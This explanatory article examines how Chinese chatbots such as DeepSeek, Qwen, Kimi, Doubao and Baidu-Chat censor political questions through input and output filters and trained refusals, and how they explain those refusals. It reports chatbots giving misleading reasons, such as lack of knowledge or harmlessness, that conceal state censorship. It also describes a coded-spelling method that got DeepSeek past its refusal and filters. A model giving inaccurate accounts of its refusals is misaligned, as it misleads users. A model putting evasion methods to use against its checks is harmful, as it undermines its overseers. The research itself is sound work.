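# How Chinese chatbots explain their own political censorship

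## How a political question passes through a Chinese chatbot

DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Doubao and Baidu-Chat are general-purpose chatbots, similar to ChatGPT, made by Chinese companies. People outside China can also use them. When asked about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, the status of Taiwan or the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, they often refuse to answer or give the government's position. They sometimes give a reason for refusing.

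In one such exchange in January 2025, a Reddit user asked DeepSeek's app, then at the top of the US App Store, which famous picture shows a man with grocery bags facing a row of tanks. The app began a correct answer, giving the picture's usual name, "Tank Man", and its date, 5 June 1989. When it reached the word "Tiananmen", an apology replaced the answer: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* confirmed the behaviour, and Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* described a screen recording in which the text disappears.

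The photograph shows an unidentified man with a bag in each hand blocking a column of Chinese army tanks. On 4 June 1989 the People's Liberation Army killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of protesters in Beijing, according to Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025). The Communist Party ordered the crackdown and still governs China. It treats the subject as a threat to its authority, so the subject remains taboo there and the authorities censor it on the mainland's internet.

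### From the question to the screen

A chatbot app is a sequence of several programs, only one of which is the language model that writes the answers. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) traced this sequence in the five services above in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they put 80 politically sensitive questions to each service in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They recorded both what the browser displayed and the raw data that passed between the browser and the company's server, then compared the two to work out where a question had stopped.

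A question travels from the app or web page to the server, where an input check scans it for forbidden content. If the check finds any, the server returns an error or a fixed sentence, and the model never answers. Ablove and colleagues found that every question stopped by such an input block contained at least one term, or combination of terms, that triggered the block by itself. The Tank Man question may have got through because it mentions a man, some bags and some tanks, but not the square or the year. When the researchers asked in Chinese what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, four of the five services blocked the question at the input.

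The service may then search the web for pages related to the question and pass them to the model as material for the answer. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped a question after the search results had reached the user's computer but before the answer began.

The model then produces its answer a few characters or words at a time, and the server forwards each piece to the browser without waiting for the rest. Users like this because they can start reading at once, but it also lets them read the opening of an answer that the service is about to withdraw.

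An output check scans the answer as the model writes it. If the check finds forbidden content, the service stops the answer, and the page usually removes the text already shown. This is an output block. It fits the Tank Man case, in which the question passed the input check, the model began to answer, and the answer disappeared once it named the place. Fortune (2025) saw the same sequence when it asked DeepSeek about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square and about the suppression of the Uyghurs.

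The last step is displaying the answer, and what the user sees can differ a good deal from what the model wrote. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen who the leader of China is, the server sent a complete, unremarkable answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a notice of a connection problem with a warning about inappropriate content. With Baidu-Chat, the browser received whole answers, but the page displayed only a fragment of them, sometimes a word or two.

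The input and output checks are service filters, software outside the model that can block a question or an answer. The apology in the Tank Man case is a stock message, a fixed text that the service, not the model, supplies in place of an answer. A user often cannot tell from the screen alone which step produced a message. Ablove and colleagues note that DeepSeek's interface gives no warning that distinguishes an input block from an output block or from a refusal written by the model. The Reddit user could tell more than most because the answer had appeared on the screen before it vanished.

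### What training puts into the model

The large language model in the middle of this chain takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers for the output check to scan. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

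*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the model learns grammar, style and many facts by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers can filter this text beforehand, but Ablove and colleagues consider it effectively impossible, at this scale, to keep out everything a censor would object to.

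In post-training, the developer teaches the model how to answer and what to refuse, usually by training it on sample questions paired with good answers and then rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. This alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate part that a user could switch off. Lin lists as a misconception the idea that the result is a neutral model with a filter added.

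Post-training can teach a model political behaviour in the same way as it teaches politeness. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that R1, the DeepSeek model of January 2025, kept up its political refusals even when it ran outside DeepSeek's service. When asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 replied that it could not answer and described itself as "an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". This is a trained refusal, which the model writes because of its training and which needs no service filter. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. This is an official-line answer, which repeats the government's position or leaves out facts the government suppresses, without refusing the question.

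R1 is also a reasoning model, which means it normally writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. Some services display this trace to users. The same model generates both the trace and the answer, token by token.

### What Chinese law requires

The main legal source is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. The heads of seven agencies, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, signed the original text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). DLA Piper's legal guide *AI Laws of the World* (2026) still listed the Interim Measures among China's AI rules in January 2026.

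Article 4 obliges those who provide or use such services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the party's official list of civic ideals. It forbids content that

- incites subversion of the state or the overthrow of the socialist system;
- endangers national security and interests, or harms the nation's image;
- incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability;
- promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred or discrimination, violence or obscenity;
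- spreads false and harmful information.

Article 4 names no events or people, so a company has to judge for itself whether an account of June 1989 harms the nation's image or undermines stability. It has good reason to judge strictly, because Article 9 holds the provider responsible as the producer of the content and Article 21 allows the authorities to suspend a service in serious cases. Article 4 also requires providers to make generated content more accurate and reliable. These duties conflict when a user asks about Tiananmen, and the easiest response is to refuse to answer.

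Under Article 14 of the Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, stop transmitting it or remove it, and must also correct the model itself through further training. A later and far more detailed national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It calls for providers to filter training data and to use keywords and classification models to check what users type, and it lists fine-tuning for safety among the measures they may take. Its appendix describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. It also describes at least 500 test questions that a model must refuse and at least 500 that it must not refuse, some of the latter about China's political system and history. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the standard. Its translators at Georgetown University's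 Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt how far the authorities can enforce its stricter demands, so it is better evidence of what regulators want than of what any one company does.

Under Article 2, the Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A laboratory in Beijing may therefore test an unfiltered model internally, and a researcher in Boston who runs a Chinese model on her own machine falls outside the rules. But Ablove and colleagues found no difference in how the services' blocking worked when they tried them from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

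### Three ways of using the same model

Most people use a Chinese model through the developer's own app or website, which includes the whole chain. Programmers more often use the developer's API (application programming interface), which lets their software send questions to the company's servers and get text back. The API bypasses the app or website, but the company's servers can still check questions before they reach the model and answers after it produces them. Article 22 of the Measures counts companies that offer a model through an API as service providers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the restrictions in Chinese models to both training and filtering at the API.

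The remaining way to use a model is to run a copy of it. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish open weights, the files of a trained model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's app. The copy may run on a researcher's own computer or on the servers of an American cloud company. Either way, it keeps its trained behaviour but runs without the developer's filters.

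| Part of the chain | Developer's app or website | Developer's API | Copy run by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output checks | Present | Possible, on the developer's servers | None from the developer; the host may add its own |
| Web search | Optional | Depends on the interface and the customer's software | Only if the host adds it |
| Behaviour trained into the weights | Present | Present | Present, unless someone has retrained the copy |
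| Developer's screen and its stock messages | Present | Absent; an error may come back instead | Absent |

Researchers can test where a refusal comes from by putting the same question to the app and to an unmodified copy of its model. If both refuse, training is enough to produce the refusal. If the app blocks a question that the copy answers, the cause is probably in the service.

This test is imperfect because the app may run a newer version of the model than the one researchers downloaded, and companies do not publish the weights of every model they offer. An app can also change the answers without a filter or retraining by adding a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Answers also vary by chance, so asking the app and the downloaded model once each proves little.

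The reasons chatbots give for refusing need the same kind of check. In January 2025 the news agency AFP asked DeepSeek why it could not go into further detail (Taipei Times, 2025). The chatbot replied that its purpose was to be "helpful" and that it had to avoid topics that might be "sensitive, controversial or potentially harmful". In the same tests it accurately listed the abuses that rights groups allege in Xinjiang, but after a couple of seconds the sentence about its "current scope" replaced the list. Both texts are worded as the chatbot speaking about itself, but the sentence about scope is a stock message from the service, while the longer explanation reads like the model's own prose. Neither mentions a filter or a law. Checking a chatbot's stated reason therefore means finding out where the text came from and whether it matches the step that stopped the answer.

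## What the chatbots say when asked why they refuse

In the same round of tests, DeepSeek also gave AFP a blunter explanation, saying it was "programmed" to give answers in line with the Chinese government's "official stance", according to AFP's *DeepSeek 'programmed' to toe Beijing line* (2025). The agency did not publish the question that drew this reply. A user who saw only this reply would take the refusal for state censorship. With only the explanation about being helpful, the same user would probably assume it was a safety rule, like the one that stops ChatGPT from giving instructions for a bomb.

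Chatbots occasionally explain a refusal because a user asked why, but much more often they give a reason unprompted, for example by apologising that they have not learned enough about the subject. Reporters and researchers have published many refusals but very few exchanges in which someone directly asked a chatbot why it refused. The clearest examples all come from DeepSeek and appeared within two weeks in January and February 2025.

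### Direct questions

AFP had first asked the app to explain what happened on 4 June 1989. DeepSeek declined with a sentence about "helpful and harmless responses". Naseh and colleagues got the same sentence from R1 outside DeepSeek's service, which suggests that the model wrote the refusal itself. When AFP asked why it could not go into further detail, DeepSeek cited its helpful purpose and the need to avoid "potentially harmful" topics. This adds almost nothing to the refusal, which already used the words "helpful" and "harmless". A model can write such an explanation by paraphrasing the refusal just above it in the conversation.

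Newsreel Asia's *DeepSeek Claims to Represent the Chinese Government* is the transcript of an English-language interview with the chatbot, dated 31 January 2025. DeepSeek had used "we" when answering questions about Taiwan and the Dalai Lama, so the interviewer asked, "When you say, 'we,' what do you mean? The Chinese government?" DeepSeek replied that it was speaking on behalf of the government and the Communist Party.

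Nothing suggests that either had appointed it to do so. The interviewer's question already contained most of the answer, and the last four sentences of the reply repeat the end of DeepSeek's earlier answer on Taiwan word for word. Official Chinese statements use "we" for the government, and a model that has begun to write in that style tends to continue in it. Newsreel Asia asked ChatGPT the same question for comparison, and it replied that it represented no government, but it had not already been writing as "we".

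The same transcript contains two refusals that the interviewer did not ask DeepSeek to explain. Asked whether the Tiananmen massacre was regrettable, it replied with the message about its "current scope". It responded to a remark about the persecution of Uyghurs with a notice that the server was busy, which may have been true, since DeepSeek was then the most popular free app in the United States.

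The fullest explanation appears in *Making DeepSeek Speak About Tiananmen* (Hombert, 2025). When Hombert, a finance professor at HEC Paris, asked DeepSeek why it refuses to talk about Tiananmen, it answered in the third person that DeepSeek does so to avoid censorship and legal trouble.

No comparable exchange with Qwen, Kimi or Ernie (Baidu's chatbot), or with any 2026 model, seems to have been published. The refusals continue, however. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, released the Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, according to Georgetown's CSET. After the release, JJ Jasser, a professor at Rollins College, asked the Kimi app about the 1989 protest. The app replied that it could not provide the information and invited another question. It gave no reason, and Jasser does not report asking for one.

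In June 2026 a blogger asked Qwen's own chat, in Romanian, whether Xi Jinping was visiting North Korea because Kim Jong Un had grown too close to Vladimir Putin. According to Ludditus' *One can’t ask Chinese chatbots literally anything about China!* (2026), Qwen began two alternative answers, one opening with an assurance that the user had understood perfectly, before the service withdrew both. Qwen3.7 Plus did answer when the blogger used it through Kagi Assistant, another company's product. Here too, the blogger did not ask Qwen why the service had withdrawn its answers.

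### The reasons by type

The most familiar reason chatbots give is limited scope or ability, as in the stock reply "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope". In another such reply, the chatbot says it is "not sure how to approach this type of question yet" and suggests maths, coding and logic instead. Futurism reported that a user got the second message when asking about criticisms of the Chinese government, and again when including Xi Jinping's name.

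A small test from June 2025 shows that such messages depend little on what the user wants. In Radio Free Asia's *Lessons from testing AI on the truth of Tiananmen* (2025), Jianli Yang, who survived the massacre, and Deyu Wang asked DeepSeek-R1 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot X1 for an introduction to the events of 1989. Both returned the scope message in identical words. Yang and Wang then posed as a parent who wanted to avoid the subject and asked for advice on what to tell a daughter. The chatbots repeated the message, although this parent wanted to avoid the subject just as the Chinese government does. The message is accurate if "scope" means what the service permits, but it omits who set the limit and why.

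In other refusals, chatbots say they lack information. In June 2024 a researcher for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked iFlytek's chatbot Spark what happened on 4 June 1989. Spark claimed that it had not learned enough about the subject. The project's *Talking Tiananmen with a Chinese Chatbot* (2024) reports that iFlytek's service immediately suspended the account for seven days because the user had sought "sensitive information", which contradicted Spark's explanation. When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek in Chinese about China's place in the organisation's press freedom index, where the country ranked 178th of 180 in 2025, the chatbot "apologised" that it had not been trained to answer, according to the organisation's *Controlling information in the age of AI*.

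A chatbot's claim that it does not know about a subject is sometimes true. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) counted refusals to questions about political figures, and a reading of the responses showed that some merely said the model did not know the person. The paper warns that these need not be intentional censorship. A model could easily lack information about a minor provincial official, but that explanation is harder to believe for the Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 1989.

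When the chatbots cite harmlessness or neutrality, they sound most like Western chatbots. Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* records DeepSeek in January 2025 refusing an English question about 4 June 1989 with the same sentence about "helpful and harmless responses" that AFP received. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) gives the example of ChatGLM, an early Chinese competitor to ChatGPT, which refused with the words "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information". DeepSeek's own answers undermine the claim to neutrality. It told AFP that it avoids weighing in on "complex and sensitive" issues such as the status of Taiwan, but when AFP asked about reunification, it declared Taiwan an inalienable part of China.

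The chatbots cite Chinese law less often, and usually as a general principle rather than the reason for a refusal. When Newsreel Asia asked DeepSeek which social media platforms and news outlets are banned in China, it named none, said that China manages the internet according to "national laws and regulations", and referred the user to official sources. When asked about Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist, a Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study claimed that no official information identified him as one and said that everyone should obey the law. The reply to AFP about the "official stance" is the plainest admission of a political rule, but it mentions neither a law nor the company. Some reasoning traces contain lists of supposed company instructions. Qwen produced one, reported in China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), only after the researchers had supplied the opening words.

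There seems to be no published example of a Chinese chatbot denying that it is censored. The closest statements are about free speech in China. In January 2025, Hong Kong Free Press asked DeepSeek about the "white paper" protests of 2022, in which people held up blank sheets against the zero-Covid rules. DeepSeek apparently took "white paper" to mean government policy papers, according to Global Voices, and added that the Chinese people "enjoy extensive freedom of speech". Qwen told Reporters Without Borders that the government guarantees freedom of expression. A chatbot could make both statements and still say that it may not discuss Tiananmen. To find out, someone would have to ask it "Are you censored?" and publish the answer.

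Many evasive replies give no reason, especially in Chinese. When Radio Free Asia also asked DeepSeek its question about 4 June 1989 in Chinese, it got a long reflection on learning from history and realising the "Chinese dream". *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested models on a set of political requests and found that 23% of answers in Chinese were deflections, such as pointing the user to official channels or heavily qualifying the help. The figure was 2% in English, where models more often refused outright. Pan and Xu, who asked about people and events, found more refusals in Chinese than in English, so the pattern may depend on the type of request. A user who gets a deflection may not notice that the chatbot avoided the request, and so may not ask why.

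| Chatbot, date and source | Where it ran; language | Question | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark, June 2024, China Media Project | iFlytek's service; Chinese | What happened on 4 June 1989 | Lack of information |
| DeepSeek, January 2025, AFP | App; language not stated | Why it could not go into further detail (paraphrase) | Harmlessness |
| DeepSeek, January 2025, AFP | App; language not stated | Not published | Official position |
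| DeepSeek, January 2025, Radio Free Asia | Online service; English | "What significant event occurred on June 4, 1989?" | Harmlessness |
| DeepSeek, January 2025, Newsreel Asia | Chat service; English | What it means by "we" | Speaks for government and party |
| DeepSeek, February 2025, Hombert | Not stated; English in coded spelling | Why it refuses to talk about Tiananmen (paraphrase) | Censorship and law |
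| DeepSeek-R1 and ERNIE Bot X1, June 2025, Radio Free Asia | Not stated | Request to introduce the "1989 Tiananmen Incident" | Limited scope |
| DeepSeek V3, second half of 2025, Reporters Without Borders | Chat service, account set to New York; Chinese | China's press freedom ranking (paraphrase) | Not trained to answer |
| Kimi K3, 2026, Jasser | App; English | "Tell me more about the Tiananmen Square protest in 1989" | None |

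### DeepSeek's explanation in the third person

Hombert first asked DeepSeek about Tiananmen in the ordinary way, and it politely declined. He then had it write in a simple coded spelling, and it summarised the protests and the crackdown, including a death toll of hundreds or possibly thousands. When he asked why it refuses to discuss the subject, it answered, still in code, that DeepSeek refuses "to avoid censorship and potential legal consequences" in countries like China. It added that ambiguous language and metaphors let people discuss such events with less risk of punishment. Hombert calls the reply candid and DeepSeek "self-conscious of the trick".

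Some of the reply is accurate. The subject is highly sensitive in China, and a company that lets its chatbot discuss it freely risks legal consequences, because the Interim Measures hold the provider responsible for what the chatbot produces. People in China also use indirect language to get past censors. The China Media Project mentions a well-known example, "May 35th" for 4 June. A model could have learned all of this from news reports and commentary.

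The passage makes less sense as an account of DeepSeek's own refusal. Someone in China may keep quiet online to avoid censorship, such as a deleted post, or a visit from the police, but a chatbot's refusal is itself the censorship. The reply also does not distinguish between the model, which cannot face legal consequences, and its developer, which can. The part about metaphors explains how people manage to speak in spite of a refusal, not why the refusal happens, and DeepSeek had used no metaphors, only the altered spelling that Hombert had prescribed. The passage most likely came from the conversation itself, since a user was asking about a forbidden subject in code and much has been written about Chinese internet users who do the same.

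DeepSeek may have used the third person because Hombert asked why "DeepSeek" refuses and the model copied the name from his question, which he only paraphrases. It may also have meant the company, in which case the first half of the reply is a fair summary of the company's position. But any well-read outsider, or ChatGPT, could have written that summary. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the press coverage of its own refusals, but the Interim Measures and reports about earlier Chinese chatbots had been public for well over a year. Hombert does not record whether web search was on. If it was, DeepSeek might have read articles about its own censorship just before answering.

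The reply also doesn't identify what blocked the original question, and it mentions neither a filter nor training. Hombert got DeepSeek to answer in altered spelling, and it even described growing restrictions on speech and dissent under Xi. An output filter that looks for particular words would miss them in that spelling. But unusual spelling can also weaken a trained refusal, since the model will have seen few examples of refusing in that form, so Hombert's success fits either cause. The motive DeepSeek gave for refusing is plausible, but the model could have composed it without any information about why it had refused.

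### What a model can base a reason on

A model writes an explanation the same way it writes everything else, by producing likely tokens one after another. This process doesn't require it to find out what caused the earlier refusal. Saying that a model "knows" something about its censorship can therefore only mean that the information is in the text it receives or was stored in its weights during training.

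Most of the text a chat model receives is the conversation so far, which the service's software sends again with each new message because the model keeps no running memory between turns. If the conversation contains a refusal, the model can quote it, elaborate on it or invent a motive for it. The model also receives the system prompt, if there is one. A system prompt that told the model to avoid Tiananmen would be the best basis it could have for explaining a refusal honestly, because it would state the rule. But a developer can also use the system prompt to tell the model how to describe itself. None of the reporters could see what instructions, if any, preceded their questions, so a reply that sounds like a recital of rules may be copied from those instructions or invented.

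A chatbot's explanation draws partly on what its model learned from published writing, including Chinese regulations and foreign reporting on censorship. Each generation of models has more of this writing in its training data. A model trained in 2026 may have been trained on hundreds of articles about DeepSeek's vanishing answers, and could describe an output block correctly just from those. A correct description from a newer model is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the same description from a model in January 2025.

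The weights also hold tendencies, left by post-training, to answer in certain ways, and a model can have some grasp of these. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* asked models to classify requests that they refuse to act on. In the Chinese-language part, four Chinese models were asked to judge each request's potential for collective action, and all 1,824 calls produced either a usable label or an explicit refusal. A model that can recognise protest in a request could also predict that it will refuse and name protest as the reason, but it would still be inferring this from the kind of request. Native speakers can similarly hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say how they learned the rule.

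How much a model's answer can reveal about a refusal depends on which part of the chain produced the refusal. If an input block stopped the question, the model has no first-hand information, because the service never ran it on that question. The model first runs when the user asks, "Why did you refuse?" The conversation it receives may include the blocked question and the stock message, placed where its own reply would normally be, in which case it will explain a refusal it did not write. If the conversation includes neither, it has to guess what the user means. The suspension of the China Media Project's account is similar. Spark's model had no part in the decision, which iFlytek's account software carried out, and may never have received any information about it.

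In an output block, the model writes an answer, but it may have no information about the deletion because the service checks and deletes the text after the model has produced it. Ludditus' *Trying to understand the stupid Chinese AI censorship* (2025) gives an example. The blogger asked DeepSeek about APT31, a hacking group that the American and British governments link to Chinese state security, and received an answer that stayed on the screen. When the blogger followed up with a question about an attack on the Czech foreign ministry, DeepSeek wrote a long, complete answer, which the service then deleted. The blogger regenerated the answer several times. Each version was slightly different, and the service deleted them all in the same way.

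The blogger saved the third attempt before it vanished. It mentions human rights in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, suggests that Beijing's critics are the group's targets, and ends with an offer of deeper analysis. It doesn't mention the two earlier deletions or the possibility of another. This is expected, because regenerating an answer normally means running the model again on the conversation up to the question, without the discarded attempts. If the user later asked the model why it had deleted its answer, it could only guess, and the honest reply would be that it hadn't, since the service deletes the answers.

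A trained refusal is different because the model itself produces it, using the same weights that later produce the explanation. But post-training changes those weights without storing the sample questions, the raters' scores or the manager's memo requesting them in a form the model can look up. Refusals can also spread unintentionally. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* notes that R1's political refusals pass to models distilled from it, which are smaller models trained to imitate its answers. Such a model may refuse questions about Tiananmen even though its own developer never asked for that. Its weights would produce the refusal but probably contain nothing about where it came from.

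### What the model sees after a deleted answer

Explanations given after an output block are the hardest to interpret, because they depend on what the service puts into the conversation. The service may leave the deleted answer in the model's input, though the user can no longer see it. If the user then asked why it would not discuss Xinjiang, the model could reasonably reply that it just had. If the service substitutes the stock message, the model will receive an apology that appears to be its own and may justify it. If the service removes the whole exchange, the model will have no record of it. A company could choose any of these designs for ordinary reasons. The same model would then give three different explanations for the same event, none of them based on direct evidence of the block.

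Published exchanges only hint at whether a chatbot can still read an answer after the service deletes it. When AFP asked DeepSeek about Taiwan, the app acknowledged that "many people" there consider it a sovereign nation, and then the service deleted the answer. When AFP then asked about reunification, DeepSeek gave the official line without trying to reconcile it with the earlier answer. This may mean the model could no longer read that answer, but it could also have read it and not addressed the difference.

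Spark told the China Media Project, in English, that the authorities closed a liberal Shanghai newspaper in 1989 for criticizing human rights abuses. When the researcher asked further questions, Spark replied as if it had never written that answer. The service may drop sensitive messages from the conversation, but the model may equally just be poor, since it also dated the closure to 1983 once and to 2006 another time, and answered an English question in Chinese. In other cases, Spark's service ended the chat and told the user to start a new one, so the user could not ask why in the same chat.

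A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could wait for an output block, then ask the chatbot to describe its previous message. They could repeat this often enough to allow for chance and compare the answers with those from conversations in which nothing was deleted. No published study seems to have done this for any of the main Chinese services.

### How reliable the transcripts are

Most of the replies are single samples. AFP, Newsreel Asia and Hombert each report what DeepSeek wrote once, and a second attempt might have produced a different reason, just as AFP got both harmlessness and the official stance from one app. Small changes in wording can matter too. In *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, Willison (2024) noted how sensitive the model appeared to be to differences in the prompt. Some answers are much more stable. When Reporters Without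 Borders asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, it received two nearly identical replies, neither of which named her. But the reasons chatbots give for refusing may be less stable than such answers, and nobody has measured whether they are.

Many of the questions are also leading. "Why do you refuse to talk about Tiananmen?" assumes both a refusal and a motive, and a model trained to be obliging will usually supply a motive. Newsreel Asia's question about "we" went further and named the Chinese government. Where the press paraphrases a question or leaves it out, as with the reply about the "official stance", readers cannot judge how much the reporter's wording influenced the answer. Reporters also have good reason to print the most striking reply they get, and an admission of following the party line makes a better headline than an apology.

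It is often unclear which system gave the reply. Hombert names only "DeepSeek", which could mean the company's app, its API or a copy on someone else's server, and the choice of host can affect the answer. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 deviated clearly from the mostly Western models used as a baseline, while the version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud business did not. On 100 questions about American politics, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable. But Naseh and colleagues found political refusals in R1 outside DeepSeek's service, so when a transcript doesn't name the host, a refusal is not enough to identify it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment* describes the existing evidence on R1's caution about China as "largely anecdotal", and the evidence on R1's explanations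 is even more so.

A systematic study of the reasons chatbots give for refusing would remove some of these doubts, but none seems to exist. Recent benchmarks score the answers but not the explanations. In September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published one that covers 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's Czech report *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in 17 to 41% of cases, and otherwise repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

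*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests how readily models, including DeepSeek V4, comply with requests that could be used in organised attempts to sway opinion. V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but 18% of those involving claims critical of China, the largest gap among 19 models. For V4 Pro, the gap was 55 percentage points. *InfoOps Bench* notes that a compliance score cannot distinguish a model that refuses because it detects harm from one whose refusals come from a content filter. A low score therefore cannot show whether a chatbot's claim to be avoiding harm is true.

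Pan and Xu's study comes closest to addressing this question. They asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while no model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. Pan and Xu also measured the length and accuracy of the answers. They warn that users may find this kind of censorship harder to detect because chatbots often apologise or offer a justification, according to Investor.bg's *Китайските AI чатботове цензурират политически чувствителни въпроси*.

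To count refusals, Pan and Xu had people read the outputs and pick out phrases that typically mark a refusal, such as ChatGLM's line about "objective information". They then searched all the answers for those phrases. They did not sort the refusals by the reason given, and they did not ask the chatbots why they refused. The design yields 14,500 answers per model in each language, so the material for a study of the reasons chatbots volunteer probably already exists.

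## Filters outside the model and the messages they display

A user who reads "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" in DeepSeek's app cannot tell whether the model wrote it. The data that the company's server sends to the browser usually reveals this. In a study presented in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference, Ablove and colleagues recorded this data for five chatbot services. They describe the study as the first to examine blocking by filters outside the model in Chinese chatbots.

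### How the study worked

From 9 to 16 March 2025, a script used each service's ordinary website as a person would. It opened a new chat, typed a question one character at a time, sent it and saved the text on the page. With web search on, the script asked each service all three language versions of the 80 questions five times each, for a total of 1,200 runs per service. Meanwhile, the researchers intercepted and decrypted the traffic between the browser and the server.

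Three experts on Chinese information controls helped pick questions likely to trigger a block, so the counts do not show how often ordinary users run into one. The script sent each question in a new chat and never followed up on a refusal to ask for the reason, so the study covers only the reasons that services display without being asked.

### Signs of a block in the traffic

DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen identify blocks with codes in their servers' responses. DeepSeek's server normally ends an answer with the code "stop". When it blocks a question at the input, it sends the code "content_filter" before any search or answer. Kimi's server sends a similar code. Qwen's server rejects the question with the error "data_inspection_failed" and a field that gives the stage of the block, here "input".

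Doubao and Baidu-Chat send no such code, so Ablove and colleagues had to infer when the chatbots blocked an input. Doubao's server responds to a blocked input with a fixed Chinese sentence, "Sorry, I can't answer your question", and a pop-up suggesting another subject. The sentence arrives all at once, whereas a real answer arrives a few characters at a time. For Baidu-Chat, the researchers counted an input block when a similar pop-up arrived and neither a search nor an answer followed.

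Doubao sometimes displayed the line "Completed thinking" before the fixed sentence, so the model may have begun work on some questions that the study counts as stopped at the input. The researchers could see only what left the server, and a server can discard text without sending any of it.

Filters can also block a question during the web search. Baidu-Chat sometimes announced what it would search for and then stopped without sending results. It uses the user's question unchanged as its search term, so a block at this stage works much like an input check. When DeepSeek blocks a question after the results have arrived, the filter code directly follows the list of links. Kimi's server sends the links, then an instruction to remove them, then its filter code. Baidu-Chat sends a complete refusal in one piece.

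At the output stage, an answer starts arriving normally. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen then cut it off with the same kinds of code as before, except that Qwen's code now includes the stage name "output". On average, DeepSeek and Qwen sent almost as much text before the cutoff as in a completed answer, while Kimi stopped earlier. Doubao's server sends most of an answer, then ends it abruptly with the fixed sentence.

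The conference slides by Ablove and colleagues include one of the answers that Baidu-Chat's page cut short, about Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution. The user saw one sentence, about China's transformation from an agricultural to an industrial civilisation. The browser had received several more paragraphs, which described how Mao consolidated his power and did not mention the deaths.

Baidu-Chat and Qwen sometimes displayed a warning without removing anything. In Qwen's case, a pop-up about sensitive content appeared briefly over an answer that stayed on the page. The matching error in the traffic came from the page's separate request to the server for follow-up questions to suggest to the user. Those suggestions, rather than the answer, may have triggered the warning, but a user couldn't have known that.

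### How much each service blocked

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Most common stage, as a share of all its blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Output, 79% |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Output, 53% |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Output, 62% |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Input, 74% |
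| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Input, 89% |

The table counts a question as blocked if the service blocked it in at least one of its five runs, which makes irregular blocking look more frequent than it was. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the questions at least once, but only 42% of all runs (504 of 1,200). By the same measure, the figure falls from 49% to 32% for Kimi and from 37% to 19% for DeepSeek.

The counts include only questions that the filters blocked, so a chatbot with a low count may still be censored in other ways. Doubao's filters stopped only 14 questions, but its model may have refused others or answered them with the official line.

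DeepSeek delivered answers much less often when it completed a web search, while Baidu-Chat delivered them much more often. Excluding questions blocked at the input, DeepSeek completed a search in 15% of runs. It delivered an answer in 22% of those runs, compared with 88% of runs in which it skipped the search. Baidu-Chat delivered an answer in 65% of runs with a completed search and in 2% of runs in which it announced a search but did not complete it.

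Search results could cause blocks by bringing forbidden material into the answer. DeepSeek's searches sometimes returned Wikipedia, the New York Times and other sites that people in mainland China cannot open. When Wikipedia was among the results, DeepSeek blocked 28 of 33 runs. But Qwen blocked only 34 of 373 runs that drew on Wikipedia, so the source alone does not explain much. The services also control when a search runs, so DeepSeek may have searched more often for the riskier questions.

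### Steady input blocks and erratic output blocks

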